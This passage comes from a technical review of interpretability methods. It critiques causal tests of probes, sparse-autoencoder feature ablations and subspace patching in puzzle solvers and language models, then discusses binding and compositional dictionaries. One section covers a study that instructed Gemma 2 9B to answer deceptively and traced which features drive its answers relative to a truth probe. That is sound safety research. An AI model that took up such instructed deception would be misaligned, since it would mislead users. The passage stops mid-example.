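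The unedited model fills in 81.8 percent of Sudoku cells correctly. Setting the high-level state to zero at every step lowers accuracy by 19.3 percentage points, to 62.5 percent. A standard Transformer of the same size that makes a single pass reaches 61.9 percent, so the edit seems to remove roughly what the model gains from repeated refinement.

Transplants do more damage. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the high-level state with the one from another puzzle, accuracy fell by 60.6 points at an early step and by 66.7 points at the last. The model's answer shifted towards the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the clues in its own puzzle. Transplanting the low-level state in the same way lowered accuracy by 2.3 points at the early step and 0.1 at the last, so for Sudoku the high-level state carries the solution.

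In mazes, the low-level state matters more at the intermediate steps. Transplanting it from another maze reduced the share of valid paths, initially 92 percent, by 43 to 56 percentage points. Transplanting the high-level state had little effect until the last step, where it reduced the share by 26 points.

Setting the low-level state to zero throughout a Sudoku lowers performance by 19.3 points, the same drop as zeroing the high-level state. Yet freezing the low-level state at an earlier value has almost no effect. The damage from zeroing therefore probably comes from giving the network a state that never normally occurs, rather than from losing information about the puzzle.

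### Properties that a probe can read

These edits replace all 512 dimensions at every cell. To find out whether editing a smaller part would be enough, Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to read properties of the puzzle from the two states. At the last step, the probes detected repeated digits in a row, column or box with 87 to 88 percent accuracy, and valid maze paths with 92 to 96 percent. In ARC-AGI-2, where the model has to infer from examples how to transform a coloured grid, a probe on the high-level state predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether the model had a cell right.

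They then removed each probe's direction from the state on Sudoku and mazes. This changed performance very little, and no more than removing a random direction did. They conclude that a probe shows what information is available in a state, but not what the model uses.

That conclusion is sound in general, but some of these probes may have learned less than their accuracy suggests. One Sudoku probe predicts whether the model has filled in a cell correctly, and it scores 82.5 percent on the high-level state. Since the model gets about 80 percent of cells right, a probe that always answered "correct" would do nearly as well. Similarly, the low-level probe for valid maze paths scores about 92 percent, and about 92 percent of the model's paths are valid. If a probe has learned little beyond the most common answer, we shouldn't expect removing its direction to do much. Other probes clearly do detect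 information in the activations, such as the one that identifies the digit in a cell from ten options with 99 percent accuracy.

Removing one direction may also leave most of a property in place. When Rodrigues and Kang trained Sudoku probes for the same property with different random seeds, the resulting directions had an average cosine of about 0.71. Removing one of two such directions leaves

$$1 - 0.71^2 \approx 0.5$$

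of the other's squared length, so the second probe might still work fairly well. For five maze properties, including dead ends and junctions, the high-level probes had cosines of 0.19 or less across seeds. A stricter test would keep removing directions until no new probe could read the property, and only then measure performance.

### Fifty strong features and fifty random ones

An SAE might find the important parts of the state where single probes fail. Rodrigues and Kang trained SAEs, mostly with 2,048 entries, on the model's states. They zeroed either the features with the largest activations or the same number of random features, and compared the effects. If the computation depended mainly on a few strongly active features, zeroing the most active ones should cause more damage.

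| Task and measure | Features removed | Change, strongest features | Change, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| Sudoku, correct cells | 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| Sudoku, correct cells | 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| Sudoku, correct cells | 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |
| Maze, valid paths | 50 | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | 50 | +1.27 | +1.28 |

All changes are in percentage points. The strongest features show a clear advantage only in the comparison with 16 features. At 50 features, the two sets are statistically indistinguishable on all three tasks.

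The released model was trained with a shortcut that passes the training signal through only the last update of each state. Rodrigues and Kang suspected that this might prevent localized features from forming, so they trained two new Sudoku models, one with the shortcut and one without. In the model with the shortcut, removing the 50 strongest features lowered performance by 1.59 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 1.37. In the model without the shortcut, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points. Training without the shortcut made removing features far more damaging but didn't concentrate the damage in the strongest features.

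They interpret these results as evidence of distributed computation, since whole-state edits have the largest effect, SAE ablations have a smaller one, single probe directions have almost none, and no small set of features stands out.

### Why the two sets might have equal effects

There is a simpler possible explanation for the equal effects. The experiment encodes the state, zeroes the chosen features and passes on the decoder's output, so it discards the reconstruction error. If $S$ is the set of removed features and $\hat h_{-S}$ is the decoder's output without them, the measured change has two parts:

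$$g(\hat h_{-S}) - g(h) = \underbrace{g(\hat h) - g(h)}_{\text{rebuilding the state}} + \underbrace{g(\hat h_{-S}) - g(\hat h)}_{\text{removing } S}$$

The damage from rebuilding the activations is the same for every choice of $S$. Rodrigues and Kang compare each edited run with the unedited model, so their figures include both this damage and the effect of editing the features in $S$. If rebuilding causes most of the damage, any two sets of features will look similarly important.

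Several results fit this explanation. In the main Sudoku SAE, 704 of the 2,048 features are never active and another 1,095 are active less than 0.1 percent of the time. A random set of 50 from the whole dictionary would therefore contain only about six of the remaining features, yet removing such a set has as much effect as removing the 50 strongest. On ARC-AGI-2, both edits improve the model by the same 1.3 points, which is hard to explain if they remove different useful features. In the fully trained model, the two losses, 29.64 and 29.63 points, are almost too similar to come from different sets.

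The Sudoku results at 32 features are also odd. For both the strongest and the random sets, removing 32 features lowers the score by about 12 points, while removing 50 lowers it by less than 4. Something shared by the two runs, such as the quality of the reconstruction, seems a more likely cause than interactions between features. Interactions could make a larger ablation less harmful, but it would be a coincidence if they did so equally for both sets. Running the decoder's output through the model with no features removed would show whether reconstruction is the cause.

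Suppose, though, that removing the features really does cause the damage. Equal effects would still not show that the computation is distributed. Imagine 250 active features, and compare two cases:

- Every feature contributes the same small amount. Removing any 50 then removes 20 percent of the signal.
- Five features contribute a fifth of the signal each, and the ranking by activation is unrelated to importance. A set of 50 contains one of the five on average, so it also removes 20 percent on average.

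The averages cannot distinguish a distributed computation from one concentrated in a few features that the ranking fails to put first. Repeated random draws of features could, because they would all have the same effect if the computation were distributed, whereas about a third would miss all five important features and have no effect if it were concentrated. Ranking the features by their measured effects would also help. Rodrigues and Kang suggest such rankings for future work and acknowledge that activation strength may be the wrong criterion.

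The dictionary may also be part of the problem. Only 249 of its features are active more than 0.1 percent of the time, fewer than the 512 dimensions of the state, so they cannot rebuild everything the state could contain, however well they are ranked. Rodrigues and Kang also found that no Sudoku feature correlated more than twice as strongly with one property as with all others. This is weaker evidence against the dictionary, because some of the properties are nearly the same. The probe directions for repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes have cosines above 0.9, so a good feature for one would correlate with all three.

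The whole-state transplants are strong evidence about which state carries the solution at which step, but it is still unclear how widely the solution is spread within that state.

### A better ranking finds more important features

How features were ranked made a large difference in an experiment on Gemma 2 9B. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". They asked which of an SAE's 16,384 features mattered for an existing linear truth probe and which mattered for the model's answer.

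For the probe, they ranked features by how closely the decoder direction $d_i$ matches the probe's weight vector $w$:

$$c_i = |w^{\top} d_i|$$

Features were ranked by their closeness to the probe and by the answer's sensitivity to them, measured as the gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits with respect to each feature's activation. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. This is more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe are not the ones the answer is most sensitive to.

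They then ablated sets of features, keeping the reconstruction error. The table shows how often this changed the model's answer.

| How they chose 16 features | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading, including activations | 17.6% |
| High in both the probe and gradient rankings | 13.0% |
| Close to the probe's direction, but not high in the gradient ranking | 6.1% |
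| Random | 1.0% |

The first row comes from a small optimisation that selects the features needed to reproduce the probe's reading. Unlike the ranking by $c_i$, it accounts for how active each feature is. Without this correction, the 16 features closest to the probe changed only 6.1 percent of answers. A feature can point in exactly the probe's direction and still contribute nothing because it is rarely active.

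In one dictionary and on one task, the effects of equal-sized feature sets differ by more than a factor of ten depending on how a researcher selects the features. Finding that strong features have about the same effect as random ones, as in the puzzle solver, is therefore only weak evidence that the computation is distributed until better rankings have also failed to beat random selection.

The random control is easy to beat because it matches the number of features but not the size of the edit. Ablating random features left the model's output probabilities almost unchanged, presumably because most of them were inactive. Ablating the set that ranked high for both probe and gradient removed 5.7 percent of the hidden state's length on average. Random features with similar activations would be a fairer comparison. The rates in the second and third rows were also closer, at 12.2 and 8.5 percent,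 when 28 features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half.

It is also unclear what the effective features represent. In a test on 800 statements, ablating 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 in the other direction, without improving accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this shift to a loss of evidence for truth, but ablating features that only make the model more likely to output the word "True" would produce the same pattern.

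Ablating 54 features that ranked high on both lists changed only 27 percent of answers, so the result isn't a clear case of concentration either. The effect grew as more features were ablated, up to about 96, and then declined. Lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them partly cancelled the earlier effect.

### Moving features between prompts

Cunningham and colleagues introduced SAEs for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and had an early success patching features from one prompt into another on the indirect-object task. According to the summary by Chen, Plaat and van Stein in *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), editing certain features changed the output much more than editing principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most. This suggested that SAEs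 isolate the causes of a behaviour better than a standard statistical method does. The later comparison with supervised dictionaries on the same task was less favourable to SAEs.

Chen and colleagues applied feature patching to chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages a model to write out its reasoning. They gave Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B school mathematics problems, each presented once alone and once after three worked examples. At the last token in layer 2, they replaced some feature values in the run without examples with values from the run with examples, then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

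In the larger model, the transfer helped. With the wider of two dictionaries, moving just two features raised the log-probability of the right answer by more than 3.2, making it about 25 times as likely. Moving more features added little. In the smaller model, the transfer did not reliably help and often made the right answer less likely.

In the larger model, random features often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs, although a gain this large from two features would normally suggest a highly concentrated signal. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, and that selecting the largest differences misses much of it.

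This inference has the same weakness as the one about the puzzle solver. The patched state comes from the decoder, so the measured gain can include an effect of reconstruction. According to the methods section, the random features came from the full dictionary, so most of them were probably inactive in both runs, and replacing zero with zero changes nothing. If patching a few such features still raises the probability of the right answer, reconstruction is a more plausible cause than a widely distributed signal. Elsewhere, the paper describes the random features as active in the run with worked examples, which would make a distributed signal more plausible.

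A second problem is that Chen and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the two kinds of prompt. Entry 17 in one dictionary may be unrelated to entry 17 in the other, just as two SAEs trained from different seeds order their features differently. It is unclear how they matched the entries, or whether the swap moved the same feature. The difference between the prompts also includes the three worked examples, so a successful transfer could carry information about the format of the answer as well as the reasoning. This experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether reasoning is concentrated or distributed.

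### One subspace for the task and the query

The evidence for concentrated computation comes mainly from subspaces that researchers found without SAEs. Xu and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, a subspace with 1,180 of the 8,192 dimensions was nearly sufficient for naming a concept from its description. Their patching results also show which parts of the prompt this subspace carries.

Each prompt had two kinds of information. A list of up to 48 examples, such as "dried grape" followed by "raisin", showed the model what to do, and a final description told it which concept to name. Xu and colleagues corrupted one part of the prompt at a time, then restored only the subspace from the original run. They report how much of the lost log-probability this recovered when the prompt contained 24 examples:

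| Corrupted part | Best recovery | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 91% | about 40 |
| Words in the examples | 88% | about 40 |
| Final description | 98% | about 42 |

Random subspaces of the same size recovered far less, and results were similar for antonyms, capitals, landmarks and national parks. The middle layers therefore seem to use one subspace for both the task and the query. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a combined request, but it corrupted only one part at a time, so it doesn't show whether the two parts would transfer together.

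The subspace also kept much of its internal arrangement when the examples changed. To test this, Xu and colleagues took the difference between two concepts in one context, rotated it to fit another context, and added it to the hidden state there. At layer 44, this shifted the model's preference from one word to the other by 17 units of log-probability, close to the effect of a patch within the same context. Single SAE features often lack this stability. But the method learns a separate rotation for each pair of contexts, so it doesn't give researchers a fixed direction to add to any prompt.

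Whether the 1,180-dimensional subspace counts as concentrated depends on the comparison. It is small relative to the model, with 14 percent of the hidden state's dimensions, but it is not small relative to the variety of the task. The dataset has 1,854 concepts, and their average states can span at most 1,853 dimensions once the overall mean is removed. The subspace has almost two thirds that many.

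The high recovery rates may also reflect the model's answers more than its representation of the requests. By the middle layers, the model may already have worked out that the word is "raisin", so restoring the subspace would restore that answer, whatever computation produced it. This could explain why the method works for antonyms, while Deng and colleagues could never switch a question to "antonym" by activating SAE features. A request for a poem has no single answer that the model could store before it starts writing.

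Information can also be concentrated in a subspace of the hidden state when many parts of the network write to it. In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, individual attention heads tended to contribute less to the subspace than in smaller models, which suggests that more heads contribute to it. The largest model had the clearest subspace, but no single head contributed much of its content.

### Six dimensions for positions in a tree

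A much smaller subspace had large effects in a simpler task. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models a small binary tree with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two or three of them, which requires knowing how the nodes are related. The main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason before answering.

Dawes and colleagues recorded the hidden states at the node numbers in the final answer and reduced them to their first ten principal components, which held about 90 percent of the variance in most layers. Within these ten dimensions, they looked for two things. A distance probe $B$ finds five dimensions in which the distance between two nodes' hidden states matches the number of steps between them in the tree:

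$$\lVert B x_i - B x_j \rVert \approx \text{steps between } i \text{ and } j$$

A depth probe finds one more direction, along which a node's position matches its distance from the root. This direction and the earlier ones together span a six-dimensional subspace.

Both probes predicted the structure of held-out trees, more accurately when the model's answer was fully correct. Probes trained on different parts of the data found similar subspaces. On trees deeper than those in the training data, the distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's correlation fell to between 0.2 and 0.3.

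Removing the six dimensions at layer 31 sharply reduced accuracy on problems the model had solved. Removing the first six principal components of the hidden states over the whole chain of thought reduced accuracy by about as much. Removing the first six principal components at the node numbers alone reduced it somewhat more, and removing the entire hidden state reduced it to zero.

This is good evidence that a few dimensions can matter a great deal, but not that these ones matter because they represent the tree. The probes search within the ten strongest components at the node numbers, and any two six-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space share at least two dimensions. The hierarchy subspace therefore has to overlap with the strongest principal components, and removing either one removes much of what distinguishes one node from another. Removing random six-dimensional subspaces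 of the same ten dimensions would show whether tree structure matters beyond this general loss of information about the nodes.

Some of the structure also lies outside the ten dimensions, since the probes improved when Dawes and colleagues kept up to 50 components. But removing this larger subspace changed the output less, so the extra dimensions helped to describe the tree without having a comparable effect on the answer.

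Outside synthetic trees, the results are weaker. For school mathematics problems, Dawes and colleagues had a language model judge which reasoning steps depended on which, and treated the result as a graph. On correct answers, removing the distance subspace lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace of the same size. In a 14-billion-parameter chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. The chat model's gap is substantial, but the probes correlated only weakly with distance in the graph (below 0.3 in both models on correctly solved problems), so it is doubtful that the edit removed a representation of the reasoning structure in particular.

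The last test used questions about common ancestors from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks. After the ablation, the model kept 52 percent of its correct answers, compared with 73 percent after a random ablation. But some wrong answers became right, so the net change in accuracy was smaller. Testing only on questions the model originally answered correctly exaggerates the harm, because an edit that changes answers haphazardly can then only lower the score.

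### The interventions compared

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models, since the strongest subspace results come from language models and the main evidence for distributed computation comes from a small puzzle-solving model. The methods also differ. The subspace studies chose directions using the structure of the model's hidden states on the task, while the studies that found no advantage for selected features ranked SAE features by activation or change in activation.

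| Study | Model | Removed or moved | Control | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and Kang | Recurrent puzzle solver, 27M | Whole high-level state, moved between Sudokus | Low-level state, moved the same way | 61 to 67 points lost, against 2 or less |
| Rodrigues and Kang | Same | One probe direction, removed | Random direction | Little effect in either case |
| Rodrigues and Kang | Same | 50 strongest SAE features, removed | 50 random features | No difference, but rebuilding the state may explain both effects |
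| Tiwari and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 16 SAE features high in probe and gradient rankings, removed | 16 random features | 13% of answers changed, against 1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | 2 to 128 SAE features, moved between prompts | Random features | Random features often did better, but the matching of features is unclear |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions, moved between prompts | Random subspaces of equal size | 88 to 98% of the loss recovered, far more than with random subspaces |
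| Dawes and colleagues | Qwen 14B, reasoning | Six dimensions, removed during tree problems | Six strongest principal components | Similar loss of accuracy |
| Dawes and colleagues | Qwen 14B, reasoning and chat | Distance subspace, removed during mathematics problems | Random subspace of equal size | 5.5 against 2.7 points lost, and 33.8 against 6.2 |

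## How models bind parts together, and dictionaries designed for combinations

The binding problem is that a hidden state can contain every part of a combination without recording which parts belong together. Suppose a picture shows a red circle and a blue square, and its code is the set of active features "red", "circle", "blue" and "square". A picture of a blue circle and a red square activates the same four features, so both pictures have the same code. Adding the decoder directions doesn't help, because a sum does not depend on how we pair its terms. Prompts with one noun, one country or one poem mostly avoid this problem, but a model that reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." has to solve it.

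Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, warn that a model's solution could mislead researchers who look for features. Suppose a model marks who does something by multiplying that word's vector by a matrix $A$, and marks who it happens to with a matrix $B$. "The dog chased the cat" then becomes

$$h = A v_{\text{dog}} + B v_{\text{cat}}$$

Swapping the animals gives a different vector, so the binding works. But "dog" now has two directions, $A v_{\text{dog}}$ and $B v_{\text{dog}}$, and an SAE may learn a feature for each. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echoes". Both features detect dogs, but steering with each may have a different effect. They call the opposite risk "dark matter": the hidden state contains the relation, but a search for meaningful single features misses it.

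### Facts stored at addresses

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* looks for this kind of dark matter in a network small enough to trace completely. Most of the details here come from *Investigating Relational Composition*, an informal write-up of what appears to be the same experiment. The network has two layers with two attention heads each, and nothing else between the input and the output. It reads five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma, and then a query. In words, the facts might be "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob lives-in London," and the query "lives-in Alice ?", with the answer "Paris". The query puts the relation first so that the network can't answer by continuing a sequence it has already read. After training on 16 million examples, the network answered every test prompt correctly.

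At each comma, one of the two heads in the first layer writes the first entity and the relation, which together serve as an address. The other head writes the second entity, which is the content stored at that address. Linear probes read the full address from the first head's output and the content from the second head's output, both with 100 percent accuracy. A probe for the content in the first head's output was never right.

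To find out how the network builds an address, the researchers averaged the first head's output for each of 1,000 pairs of entity and relation, then fitted a sum:

$$\text{address}(\text{entity}, \text{relation}) \approx \mu + u_{\text{entity}} + v_{\text{relation}}$$

This explained 99.8 percent of the variance between pairs, so the network doesn't use an unrelated vector for each pair. There appear to be 100 entities and 10 relations, in which case 110 vectors can represent all 1,000 pairs.

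If the network put two addresses into the same hidden state, addition alone could not preserve which person goes with which relation, because the addresses for (Alice, lives-in) and (Bob, works-in) have the same sum as those for (Alice, works-in) and (Bob, lives-in). The network avoids this by storing each fact at its own comma, so that the shared position binds one address to one piece of content.

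To find the right comma, an attention head in the second layer takes the dot product of a vector at the question mark with a vector at every comma. If the vectors for different entities and relations were perpendicular and had length 1, the varying part of the score would be 2 for a fact that matches both the entity and the relation, 1 for another fact about Alice, and 0 for an unrelated fact. These scores are additive, but the head turns them into weights with a softmax, which gives almost all the weight to the highest score when the gaps are large. This nonlinearity lets the head require both matches at once. In the actual network, both heads gave the correct comma the highest score on every test prompt.

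The researchers also tested the address causally. When they put an address that matched the query at the comma of a different fact, the network no longer clearly favoured either answer, as expected if two facts share an address. When they also corrupted the original address, the network switched to the other answer. On average, the difference between the two logits went from 24.46 in favour of the right answer to 24.49 in favour of the other.

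This is strong evidence that the address selects the answer, but weaker evidence that the two parts of the address work independently, because the intervention moved whole addresses. A more specific test would replace $u_{\text{Alice}}$ with $u_{\text{Bob}}$, leave the relation unchanged, and check whether the network retrieves the corresponding fact about Bob.

### What SAEs recovered from the addresses

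The researchers trained two SAEs, one on the address head's output and one on the residual stream after the first layer. Each had 1,024 entries and an average of eight active features. Both explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the network kept its full accuracy when it ran on SAE reconstructions.

The researchers then tested whether individual features corresponded to the variables. For each entity, relation or pair, they found the feature that identified it best and computed its F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of relevant cases in which the feature is active), and a perfect feature scores 1.

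| What the feature should identify | Where | Mean F1 of the best feature |
|---|---|---|
| First entity | address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | address head | 0.778 |
| Second entity (the content) | residual stream | 0.958 |
| Pair of first entity and relation | residual stream | 0.195 |

Both accounts emphasise that SAEs don't represent the pair as a single clean feature, although a probe reads it perfectly. But that is also what we should expect from an ideal dictionary for an additive address. Such a dictionary has a feature for each entity and each relation, and none for pairs. The best feature for (Alice, lives-in) is then "Alice", which catches every case but is right only one time in ten if there are ten equally common relations. Its F1 score is

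$$\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

which is close to the 0.195 that the SAE achieved. The probe does better because it can add a score for "Alice" to a score for "lives-in".

The scores in the first two rows are better evidence of a failure, since the ideal dictionary would score 1 on both. An SAE should be able to split a sum of two parts, and this one had far more entries than it needed. It may have failed because an entity never appears at a comma without a relation. The same kind of co-occurrence encouraged SAEs to learn diagonals in the earlier experiment with two pairs of features. The sparsity limit may also matter, because an SAE that can use eight features for a two-part address doesn't have to use one feature per part. Repeating the experiment with a limit of two would show how much of the failure comes from the higher limit.

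One example is enough to prove that a dictionary can achieve near-perfect reconstruction and full task accuracy without listing the variables a network uses, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It is also unclear whether large language models build addresses by addition. *Investigating Relational Composition* cites work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found evidence that language models connect entities to their attributes through vectors that act like ID numbers, but how a model constructs those vectors is a separate question. In ordinary text, several facts may also have to share a hidden state, which would make plain addition ambiguous.

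### Order stored in the strengths

A network can also bind parts by how strongly it represents each one. *Order by Scale* describes a small attention-only transformer that encodes order in a weighted sum, so "A then B" could become $0.7 v_A + 0.3 v_B$ and "B then A" could become $0.3 v_A + 0.7 v_B$. The same two features are active in both cases, and only their relative strengths indicate the order.

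An SAE can preserve this information. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports that SAEs trained on a toy model of this kind learn features whose activation values correspond to different orders. Recording only which features are active would lose the order, even though the SAE had kept it. The adjective experiments of Bolik and colleagues recorded only this, so they could not have detected binding by strength. Nobody has yet shown that large models rely on binding by strength.

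### Days on a circle

Other concepts don't fit on a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* defines a two-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent coordinates, or into parts that don't occur together. Otherwise the feature is irreducible, meaning it needs several dimensions. Latitude and longitude are reducible in the first way if they vary independently. Breeds of dog are reducible in the second way if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

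Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE features with similar decoder directions and rebuilding hidden states from one group at a time. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. For the days, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of mutual information under every rotation, so no choice of axes made them independent.

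A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. In an idealised version, day $n$ has the position

$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/7),\; \sin(2\pi n/7)\big)$$

and adding two days is a rotation by about 103 degrees. Saturday plus two days then lands on Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. But vector addition gives strange results on this circle. The sum of the vectors for Monday and Wednesday points exactly at Tuesday, with a length of 1.25. Steering with a "Monday" feature and a "Wednesday" feature together could therefore push the model towards a day that neither feature represents, even if each works well alone.

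Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to solve problems such as counting forward from a given day or month. After intervening on the circles in both models, they concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) report in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that moving the hidden state at a day or month token around its ring changed Mistral 7B's probabilities for the names of days or months.

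These results support a form of concentration, since the model uses information carried in a plane. But that information depends on position in the plane, which the strength of one feature cannot specify. The interventions also change one concept at a time, so they don't show what happens when a researcher changes the day together with something unrelated.

### Small subspaces in place of single directions

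An SAE whose features are single directions can represent a circle accurately only if it uses many features or activates several at once. If only one of $N$ evenly spaced features may be active at a time, with a positive or negative strength, the largest error is $\sin(90^\circ/N)$ times the radius. Keeping that error below 10 percent of the radius takes 16 features, and below 1 percent takes 158. If two features may be active together, two perpendicular directions can reconstruct every point exactly. Because SAE activations cannot be negative, a real SAE would need three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart.

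Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this. Take a feature of size $t$ that varies in $d$ dimensions, and allow at most $k$ active dictionary entries, with $k$ smaller than $d$. If the feature takes values in a full range of directions, the number of entries needed to keep the error below a small $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For the circle with one active entry, the exponent is 1, so halving the error requires about twice as many features. For a four-dimensional feature with one active entry, it requires about eight times as many.

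Allowing more active features doesn't remove the incentive to split, because extra directions between the perpendicular ones, like the diagonals in the earlier toy experiment, still reduce the activation penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding a direction can lower the training loss even when the existing directions already span the feature. Their proof covers SAEs with an activation penalty and does not extend to TopK SAEs.

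Their alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), replaces each decoder direction with a small matrix $D_g$ and each activation with a short vector $z_g$. With biases left out, the reconstruction is

$$\hat h = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g$$

where $S$ contains the $s$ groups that the encoder keeps for a given hidden state. Sparsity now limits the number of groups, and a group can use all of its coordinates at once. Training also penalizes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so that groups drop dimensions they don't need. In an idealised case with a single feature, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution is one group that recovers that feature's subspace.

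In Mistral 7B, one SASA group contained a complete ring of months in calendar order. Dalili and Mahdavi compared 8 groups with 77 ordinary SAE features that respond to month names. The 2 dominant groups accounted for 67 percent of the groups' total activation size, while the 12 dominant features accounted for 28 percent of the features' total activation. The comparison is somewhat biased towards SASA, because 2 of 8 is a larger share than 12 of 77 and a group has more coordinates than a feature.

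With equal budgets on GPT-2, SASA had less absorption than ordinary SAEs and better predicted the members of a concept family from a few coordinates, but its reconstructions were worse. These tests measure the code and the reconstruction, while the interventions on days and months concern the hidden state's position on a ring. Neither tests causal composition, which would require changing two groups separately and together and comparing the effects. SASA's entries are also harder to use, because a researcher has to work out what the positions within a group mean before choosing one to steer towards.

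### Products of features

SASA still adds its groups together. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue that some combinations need a direction that none of the parts supplies. If an ordinary SAE represents "Starbucks" through features for "star" and "coffee", its decoder produces the same sum as for a text where the two merely occur together. A separate "Starbucks" feature can avoid this confusion, but then the code no longer shows the parts.

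PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds products of activations to the decoder:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

Here $a_i$ is the ordinary decoder direction, $b_{ij}$ is a direction for a pair, and $c_{ijk}$ is one for a triple. The autoencoder learns $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ during training, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE. The product of the "star" and "coffee" activations is zero unless both features are active, so the pair's direction can represent something that appears only in their combination.

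A dictionary with 16,384 features has about 268 million ordered pairs, far too many to give each its own vector. PolySAE therefore computes a small number $R$ of weighted sums of the activations, such as 64, and squares them:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} \Big(\sum_i u_{ir} z_i\Big)^2 q_r$$

Expanding the square produces a term for every pair of features, and all the pairs share the $R$ output directions $q_r$. This adds only about 3 percent more parameters for GPT-2 Small, but every pair's contribution must lie in the same 64 dimensions or fewer. The squares also include each feature multiplied by itself, so doubling a feature's activation no longer simply doubles what it adds to the hidden state.

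Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs in 12 settings, using three types of SAE on each of four models with up to 2 billion parameters. PolySAE had higher reconstruction error in seven settings, lower in three and equal in two, though most differences were small. This is surprising, because PolySAE's decoder can do everything an ordinary decoder can. If the hidden states contained much that only products of features could explain, the error should have fallen. Either training fails to find the best solution, or ordinary dictionaries already cover most of that content with specialised features.

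PolySAE's clearest gains were in classification tasks, such as identifying a language or a profession. When the classifier used one feature per task, PolySAE raised the average F1 score by about 8 percentage points. With TopK SAEs, the score rose from 67.1 to 77.9 on GPT-2 but only from 67.7 to 68.4 on Gemma 2 2B. When the classifier can use five features, the gap on GPT-2 shrinks to 2.4 points (82.3 for the ordinary SAE and 84.7 for PolySAE), so the ordinary code has most of the same information, spread over more features.

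Whether the learned products represent composed meanings is less clear. The strength of a pair's interaction has almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features are active together, which Koromilas and colleagues interpret as a sign that the products capture more than co-occurrence. But random interaction weights would presumably also have a correlation near zero. They also had GPT-4o-mini score how well each of 70,000 interactions matched the concept implied by its two features, and 12 percent scored above 0.9. That percentage would be more informative if compared with the percentage for randomly matched features.

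They tested steering on GPT-2 Small with 27 combined concepts and 12 prompts for each. For every concept, they added the two ordinary decoder directions at layer 8:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha(a_i + a_j)$$

PolySAE's directions moved the intended word up the model's ranking of next tokens in 230 of 324 cases and down in 3. PolySAE's average result was better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. When the prompt asked for the name of a controversial cross-border pipeline, steering with "canada" and "oil" produced "Keystone XL" with PolySAE's directions and "Trans Mountain pipeline" with the ordinary SAE's. Trans Mountain is also a Canadian oil pipeline, so the ordinary SAE's directions had arguably combined the two concepts as well.

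This experiment tests combined steering causally, but it adds only $a_i$ and $a_j$, leaving out the new part of PolySAE, the product direction $b_{ij}$. The result shows that training with products may yield better ordinary directions. The experiment also has no runs with $a_i$ or $a_j$ alone, so we cannot calculate the interaction between them. The pairwise terms that Ma and colleagues fitted describe interactions in the output, which can arise in later layers even when the decoder is linear. To test whether the model uses a product direction, one could remove only $\lambda_2 z_i z_j b_{ij}$ (and the matching term with $i$ and $j$ swapped) from a natural hidden state and check whether "Starbucks" becomes less likely while "star" and "coffee" keep their effects.

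### New combinations

Changing the decoder does not help if the encoder misreads new combinations of parts. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often confuse representing concepts linearly with being able to read them out linearly. A model may represent concepts as a sum of directions even though no linear readout can recover them all.

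A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a hidden state with two dimensions represents three concepts by directions 120 degrees apart:

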